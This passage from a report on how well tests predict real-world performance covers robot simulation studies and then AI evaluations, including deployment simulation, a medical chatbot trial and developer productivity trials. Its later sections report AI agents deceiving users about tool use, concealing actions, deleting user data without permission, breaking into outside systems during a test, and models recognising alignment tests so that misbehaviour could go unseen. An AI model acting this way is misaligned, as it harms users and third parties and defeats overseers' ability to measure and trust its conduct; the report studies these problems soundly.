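*r* = Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*fᵢ* − *f̄*) / √[Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²],

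where *s̄* and *f̄* are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Many investigators also calculate the Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to the programs' ranks.

In this invented example, four programs keep their order but all do worse in reality.

| Program | Simulated success | Real success |
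|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% |

The Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.98, yet every real success rate is 30 to 40 percentage points lower than the test rate. A buyer who relies on the test will correctly choose program 1, but it will work far less often than the nine times in ten a commander might expect.

A simulation can also rank programs in the wrong order and still have a high Pearson correlation with reality. Suppose three programs score 60%, 62% and 64% in simulation and 45%, 42% and 40% in reality, while a fourth scores 5% in both. The simulation reverses the order of the top three, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.99, while the Spearman correlation is only 0.2.

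### Sliding along the walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), an early study of this kind, tested nine learned navigation programs in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and in a replica of it, built from a scan in a simulator called Habitat. Each program had to drive a small wheeled robot past tall cardboard boxes and stop within 20 centimetres of a given point. In the real room, each program made three attempts at five routes in each of three box layouts, for a total of 405 runs. These took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

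The team began with roughly the settings of a 2019 navigation competition held entirely in Habitat. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. For a measure that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and nine of the 36 pairs of programs ranked in the opposite order in reality. All but one of the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their simulated success rates barely differed, although their real success rates varied widely.

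One cause was a flaw in the simulator, Habitat. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many video games do. Habitat also recorded each slide as a straight line between its two ends, even if that line ran through a wall. A program could therefore get round a corner by driving into it, and its recorded route could be shorter than the shortest possible one. Training rewarded short routes, so the programs learned to do this. The real robot could not slide, because it stopped as soon as its bumper touched anything.

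The researchers then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, combined with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route measure, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five.

These improved figures are probably too favourable, because the team chose the settings using the same nine programs and the same room. With only nine programs, the correlations are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the second, so the two overlap. The flaw itself is still clear, because turning off sliding also cut the programs' scores in simulated copies of other buildings, in one case from 0.66 to 0.35 on the route measure.

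The room was easy to navigate. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) points out that it had large boxes, an even floor and no doors. Kadian and colleagues themselves said it was suitable for checking a simulator but not for measuring how well a robot navigates.

### Simulated scores for general-purpose programs

Most recent studies test vision-language-action models, which are general-purpose programs that control a robot arm according to typed instructions such as "put the cup in the bowl". In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a set-up with a 3D-printed arm and ran five of these programs in it. None had trained on real data from that set-up. He then ran the same programs on the physical arm, in surroundings that were not in their training and with some unfamiliar objects. The programs ranked in the same order in both tests, which would happen by chance once in 120 times.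 But the simulation overestimated every program's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points.

Larger comparisons also support simulated rankings. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real tasks and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. It had fewer real results for opening and closing things, and the correlations there were positive but less certain. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tested only whether simulation could identify the better of two programs, which it did in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the first program succeeded in 40% of real runs and the second in 35%, a difference of one run in 20, but their simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. A buyer relying on the simulation would have been very confident in the second program, although choosing it would have made little difference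 to real performance.

Some high correlations are calculated across tasks rather than across programs. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for a single program's success in several general handling tasks. This shows that tasks that were hard in simulation were also hard in reality, but not that the simulation can be used to choose between programs.

Simulation can also help engineers decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a program that packed soft toys did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot. An engineer could have picked the better version from the simulation results alone.

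Simulations overestimate success in some studies and underestimate it in others, so users cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. In *GSWorld* (2025), two programs trained on real data scored 6 to 20 points lower in simulation than in reality, depending on the task. Programs may do best in the kind of setting that supplied their training data, which would also fit Hickok's results. But this explanation does not fit *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), in which programs also trained on real data scored slightly higher in simulation.

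Part of the disagreement must come from the small number of real trials. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers typically compare programs on only 20 to 30. For a program that succeeds half the time, that gives a margin of error of 18 to 22 percentage points.

A good correlation also applies only to the simulator, robot and programs that produced it. Hickok cites a study of 1,115 real runs in which rankings from SIMPLER, an established simulator that had earlier predicted real rankings, matched the real ones only weakly. He also cites work on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, in which programs' scores fell from above 90% to below 30%, and some to zero, after modest changes to the tasks.

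### Blind comparisons in ordinary rooms

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared programs on real robots at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm on a movable table. Each evaluator arranged a scene, invented a task and ran two programs one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator then scored how far each program had got and chose the better one. Every comparison can use a new scene, whereas DARPA could use each secret course only once.

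The network made 612 such comparisons of seven programs. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five programs on every task, making 4,284 runs in all. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to the full ranking than that from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per program. The check favours the network, because its comparisons and the full ranking came from the same scenes. Still, it supports the idea that a test in a few fixed scenes poorly predicts performance across many.

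The programs worked well with different backgrounds and camera positions. They were better at moving objects than at using tools, handling cloth or following instructions with several steps. According to a language model's summary of the evaluators' comments, the strongest program often froze after one failed attempt and did worse in dim light. Both weaknesses would matter for a robot working in the voids of a collapsed building.

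In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons of eight systems at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. Three of the systems were general AI models with no special training in robot control, and they did about as well as the specialised programs.

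Since almost every task was different, the researchers had to separate a system's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it happened to receive. They used a formula that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests of people:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)),

where *θ* is the system's ability and *β* the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If the difficulty exceeds the ability by 2, it is 12%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with help from the operators' own ratings of difficulty.

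Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, and no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 31% on the tasks that operators rated easiest to 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

The researchers also checked whether the systems' ranking at some sites predicts their ranking at others. They repeatedly split the sites into two halves at random and ranked the systems separately in each. For two types of robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For a third, the cheap arm that Hickok also used, the figure was only 59%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

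In a second test, five of the programs learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot at the test site, and then attempted each task 25 times. Success rates were far higher than in the first test. The best program averaged 84% on one type of arm and 94% on a two-armed robot, but no program completed any of the five tasks set for a walking humanoid.

These results barely predicted the ranking in the open comparisons. For the three types of robot used in both, the Spearman correlations between the two sets of results were −0.20, −0.40 and 0.20. The program that came first on the single arm after the demonstrations had been last of the five in the open comparison. With only five programs, each correlation is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one, and the tasks also differed. But the results do not support the assumption that the best robot after practice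 at one site will be the best elsewhere. The DARPA teams that rehearsed on replicas had a milder form of this problem.

### Three robots at work in public

Most of these tests involved robot arms at tables. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) followed three service robots in Germany from controlled tests into public places between 2023 and 2025. One recommended books in a library, one picked up litter in a park and one swept a pedestrian underpass. The study included a workshop to agree on measures and two one-day evaluations of each robot. A panel of four to seven specialists attended each evaluation.

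| Robot | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Library assistant | 36% on a checklist for one conversation | 43% for one conversation |
| Litter collector | Missed seven items in each of two runs on artificial grass | Collected 16 of 23 items on a lawn and all 15 on gravel |
| Underpass sweeper | Removed 19 of 20 items, including all ten coffee spills, at 13.5 square metres a minute | Worked at 14.5 square metres a minute, but spread the coffee around |

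Each test was run only once or twice, so the percentages mean little and the causes of failure are more informative. On artificial grass, the litter collector mostly missed things it had not learned to recognise, such as rubber bands and cable ties. On the real lawn, it missed bottle caps that had sunk into the grass and left other litter behind because it steered around people. Tests on artificial grass laid over concrete could not have revealed either problem. The sweeper's controlled test predicted its speed almost exactly but did not accurately predict its performance on coffee.

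The result also depended on whose count was used. The panel counted only the 23 items it had scattered on the lawn. The robot's log for the same 41 minutes listed 219, because it included litter already on the lawn and some rotten leaves that the software misclassified as cigarette butts.

The panel tested safety only in the controlled settings. It used stand-ins for a small child, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill, and the litter collector's camera failed to detect the thin chrome grill leg. Memmesheimer and colleagues say the panel did not repeat these tests in public because the robots had not changed. This reason is weak because the surroundings had changed. They also say elsewhere that the robots were under continuous development and that nobody systematically recorded the software versions.

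The researchers conclude that very different robots can share a procedure for choosing measures, but not a fixed set of measures. Under their procedure, a team describes the job, justifies each measure and records any changes. The procedure covers the task, the robot's interactions with people, safety and cost, and a good result in one area cannot make up for a failure in safety. The case against a fixed set is convincing, because the panel's own general checklist for interactions with people was too long and vague to use unaltered. The evidence for the procedure is weaker. Largely the same group of institutions applied it to three robots, and the researchers say it still needs trying elsewhere. They also did not test whether measures chosen this way predict later performance any better.

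### How much carries over to rubble

The method would work for rescue robots, with NIST's lanes as the test and a training ruin as the real setting. Replacing the lanes with a simulation would be harder, because the best results come from close copies of the real site. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in their scan of a room, the correlation dropped by 23%. The models of the Surfside pile made with drones were much too rough for this purpose. A simulation of typical rubble might still rank robots correctly, but someone would have to check it against real rubble first.

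The researchers in these studies also made only modest changes of setting. Of Murphy's five factors, they mostly varied the task and the surroundings. None of them tested how well a program works when the robot has thrown a track or has mud on its lens, although the condition of the machine is one of the main uncertainties in a collapsed building. Hickok confirmed by remote control that the arm could pick up every object, so that any failure could be attributed to the program.

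These tests also did not have to account for tired operators, because the programs worked by themselves. Most rescue robots have a driver, so a rescue version of the experiment would need real crews, some of them short of sleep. It would produce results far more slowly, because a driver cannot complete hundreds of simulated runs in a minute.

The very low success rates on hard tasks also make it difficult to compare systems. At 0.4%, a system succeeds about once in 250 attempts, so a hundred runs of each would usually fail to show which of two systems is better. If rubble is as hard for learned programs as those tasks were, investigators will have to score partial progress, such as how far a robot got into a void, to rank the robots.

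## 2019–2026: AI systems tested before use in new settings

The AI systems that most people use, such as chatbots and software agents that write code or edit files, have no body. Their developers, like those of rescue robots, test them and then release them into conditions the tests did not cover. The tests have ranked systems well when the new setting closely resembled the test setting. They have predicted less accurately how often a system will succeed or misbehave, and they have missed a great deal when the result depended on the person using it.

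### From one image test to the next

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to compare object-recognition programs. Developers tuned their programs against the same test photographs year after year, so high scores might have meant only that the programs suited those photographs. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test of 10,000 photographs using the original procedure. They took pictures from the same website, uploaded at about the same time, and paid online workers to check them under the same instructions.

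Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the programs hardly changed. The best program on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new one, while the programs in 21st and 30th place stayed there. A straight line fitted the results closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A program with 80% on the old test would therefore score about 69% on the new one, and a program with 70% would score about 58%, so a lead of 10 points would grow to 11. If the programs had merely adapted to the old pictures, the newest programs should have lost the most, because their developers had the most chances to tune them. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to slightly harder pictures. When they used only the easiest candidate pictures in the new test, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The choice of pictures,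 which few users of a program would ever hear about, therefore changed scores by more than 10 points.

This was a very small change of setting, like moving a robot from one stepfield to another that a second laboratory built from the same plans.

Scores on tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots and agents, also predict one another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used older models' results to estimate a new model's remaining test scores from a few known ones. For eight models released in early 2025, the median error was between 3 and 8 points with five known scores, and under 4 points with ten. A developer could therefore skip some tests, but tests can predict one another's scores and still fail to predict what happens after release.

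### Forecasting how a chatbot will misbehave

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has results from both before and after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer, unreleased model write the next reply. A third model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. After each release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

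Their simplest question was whether each kind of misbehaviour would be more or less common in the new model than in the old one. They compared their simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which are made up of difficult messages that made earlier models misbehave. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the standard tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, and the simulation did so 92% of the time. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 12 correct predictions out of 13, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, the standard tests resemble a robot course that contains only the worst obstacles, and they seem to have been a poor guide to ordinary use.

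Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Across 60 pairs of forecast and result, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of it may arise because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would also have done well. For GPT-5.4, the one release for which Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially, however, it was more accurate in eight.

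The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so changes in what users asked could not explain them. The simulated surroundings differed from the real ones, as they did in the robot simulator that let robots slide along walls. With a perfect copy of the surroundings, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

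Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a language model imitate the responses of the software an agent was using. When the imitating model had only basic information, a second model mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When the researchers added the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to the network, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

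Because outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the method picked the better of two models about 64% of the time, so even fairly old records of real use had some predictive value.

### Unpublished physics problems and open-ended research

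AI systems can also do very well on problems they have not met before. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 calculations with unpublished answers from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working as an agent, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3, and solved 46 without web access. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts rechecked their own solutions and found mistakes.

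With 49 successes in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 89% to nearly 100%, which is strong evidence that performance transfers to new problems of the same kind. The ranking of the five agents also stayed mostly the same when Chandra and colleagues removed web access. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 moved into a tie with Astra for first place, and the bottom two agents swapped places.

The problems were new but could be solved with existing techniques. Most contributors had altered a calculation from one of their recent papers, and every problem had a single numerical answer that a computer could check. In Murphy's taxonomy of novel use, the mission stayed the same and only the details changed. Chandra and colleagues found that agents were not as good at choosing an interesting problem, or at switching to an easier one when the first proved too hard, though they could not quantify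 this.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They asked leading agents to carry out AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Rejection is a coarse measure, since reviewers also reject many papers by people, but other evidence also supports the existence of a gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the non-profit evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests clearly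 useful.

The likely reason is that developers can train a model automatically on problems whose solutions a computer can check. These problems are also easy to put in a test, so tests will tend to contain the kind of work that models have practised most, much as a published robot course contains the obstacles that teams have rehearsed.

Results from everyday work inside AI companies are uneven. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its agents handled its own researchers' tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. A manager could learn little about either kind of work from an average success rate.

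Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal results from OpenAI and Google with METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. At 80% success, he estimates that the horizon from tests is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's real work, which he puts at about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The ratios are rough because he inferred the test horizons from a general index of ability. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible as described, an objection he addresses. Even if the OpenAI ratio is five times too high, the tests would still overstate the horizon more than sixfold.

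### Patients and programmers

Many tests of AI software leave out the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant played a patient, for example a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

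Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the complete cases directly to the chatbots and, in a separate experiment, had a language model play the patient.

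| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with the complete case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Language model playing the patient, with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots chose the right action no more often than people without them. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without chatbots.

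A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when the chatbot had the complete case. One reason is that participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. Chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct, so participants had to pick the right one without medical training. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

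Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the chatbots on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Results with simulated patients were only weakly related to the actions people chose and unrelated to the conditions they named. When given the complete case, Llama 3 did best of the three chatbots, at 99%, and Command R+ did worst, at 91%, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with people. The margins of error overlap, so the reversal could be chance, but Llama 3 no longer had a lead.

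The rescuers in New York who overlooked a victim's head and hand on video made a similar kind of error. Murphy attributes operator error mostly to designers, and a chatbot's designer also has to deal with the fact that the user is the chatbot's only source of information about the patient. Doctors ask questions to fill the gaps, and the chatbot's performance might have dropped less if it had done so more thoroughly. Robot tests are better than medical exams in one respect, because NIST has a person operate the robot, even if that person is the developer's own expert. A researcher who types a complete case into a chatbot plays the same role as that expert.

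The participants were not ill or frightened. Fear might make real patients worse at using a chatbot, but real patients can also feel their own symptoms. The chatbots tested are now old, and current ones have far more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it's unclear whether their users would do better. The trial is still good evidence that an exam score cannot replace a trial with users, though it does not give today's success rate.

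METR's trial with programmers had a similar purpose. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. AI models already scored impressively on tests, and earlier experiments, often with artificial tasks, had generally found that AI tools made programmers faster. But in this trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

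A second experiment began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI now reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures very weak evidence and believes the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The developers therefore left out the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, which made AI look less useful. Selection has the opposite effect on the field record of rescue robots, which looks better because rescuers leave behind robots they expect to fail.

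*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, which does not match METR's figures. Its summary of workplace data is more useful. Among 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual gains persisted until at least May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. A trial that times individual developers does not measure the work their colleagues have to do afterwards.

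By autumn 2026 the speed-up was clearer, at least at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was accelerating research there, and Naam reports that it found an acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot compare that evidence with the models' test scores.

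### Incident reports as field records

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest counterpart to Murphy's records of robot deployments. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR drew 18 from its own tests of agents' abilities and 24 from public documents, most of which it believes describe real use. Two companies anonymously supplied one case each. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five the concealment might have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

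The catalogue shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well. Its contents also depend on who publishes. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, and three from OpenAI. That probably reflects the detail in Anthropic's reports more than the behaviour of its agents. CRASAR accounts for a large share of the robot records for a similar reason.

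Developers may also leave out repeated failures. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it resembled others it had already shared. If companies report only new kinds of incident, their reports can cover the range of failures well but badly understate how many occur. OpenAI also said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

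Some of the failures were predicted before release. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records reports from several software developers that the model had deleted their data without permission. OpenAI had warned of such risks, but this did not prevent the losses. Calculator hacking, by contrast, first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automatic search through simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. They tested the search after the fact on a single, fairly common behaviour, so the result does not show how many rarer ones it would miss.

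A test can also cause an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that, during a test of their hacking ability, its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that leaves its test environment may reach systems belonging to people who did not agree to take part, whereas a robot that leaves the lane in a NIST test is only given a fault.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes sorting the causes of such incidents into system, contextual and cognitive factors, much as Carlson and Murphy sorted robot failures into physical and human ones. It also recommends that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. The companies own these logs, but software incidents are still easier to record than rescue robot failures, because a computer can log every action automatically, while a rescue crew has no time to take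 notes during a search.

### Millions of trials, and models that recognise tests

A developer can test software far more often than anyone can test a robot. Thirty successes in a row on a stepfield are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A million conversations without a particular failure reduce that limit to about three in a million. But popular software also gets far more use. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about ten times a day.

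The more important difference is that developers can sample real use. Nobody knows what share of the conditions in rubble a robot course covers, which is the quantity *c* in the earlier example with robots A and B. A random sample of last month's conversations contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, so the developer does not have to guess how much of real use the test covers. This works only while next month's conversations resemble last month's. A hospital that installs a chatbot in its emergency department for the first time has no earlier conversations to sample, so its position is much closer to that of a fire chief with a new robot.

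Developers can also watch software in use and correct every copy at once. The snake robot, in contrast, apparently still lacked a microphone in the field nine years after Mexico City. But each correction makes the system slightly different from the one they tested, as the drone manufacturer's update did during Hurricane Harvey. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over one ChatGPT model's lifetime than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions in the meantime.

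Some AI models can distinguish tests from real use, which a tracked robot cannot do. Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests and wrongly labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. They relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

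That result shows an ability that a model may not use unless asked. How often a model uses it unprompted is a better indication. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from these tests, depending on the type, GPT-5.2's reasoning included an unprompted statement that it was probably in an alignment test. The same happened in 0.018% of real conversations.

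If a model misbehaved in 1% of the conversations it took to be real and never in those it took to be tests, then at the detection rates above, a traditional test would show misbehaviour in about 0.01% of cases. The rate in real use would be 0.95%, over 80 times as high. Repeating the test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Being in a test lane does not make a rescue robot drive more carefully, although it might make the operator more careful.

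More realistic tests reduce this problem. In the simulated conversations, all three of the team's measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. AI testers have a stronger reason to make tests realistic than robot testers do, because an artificial setting does not prompt a robot to behave differently.
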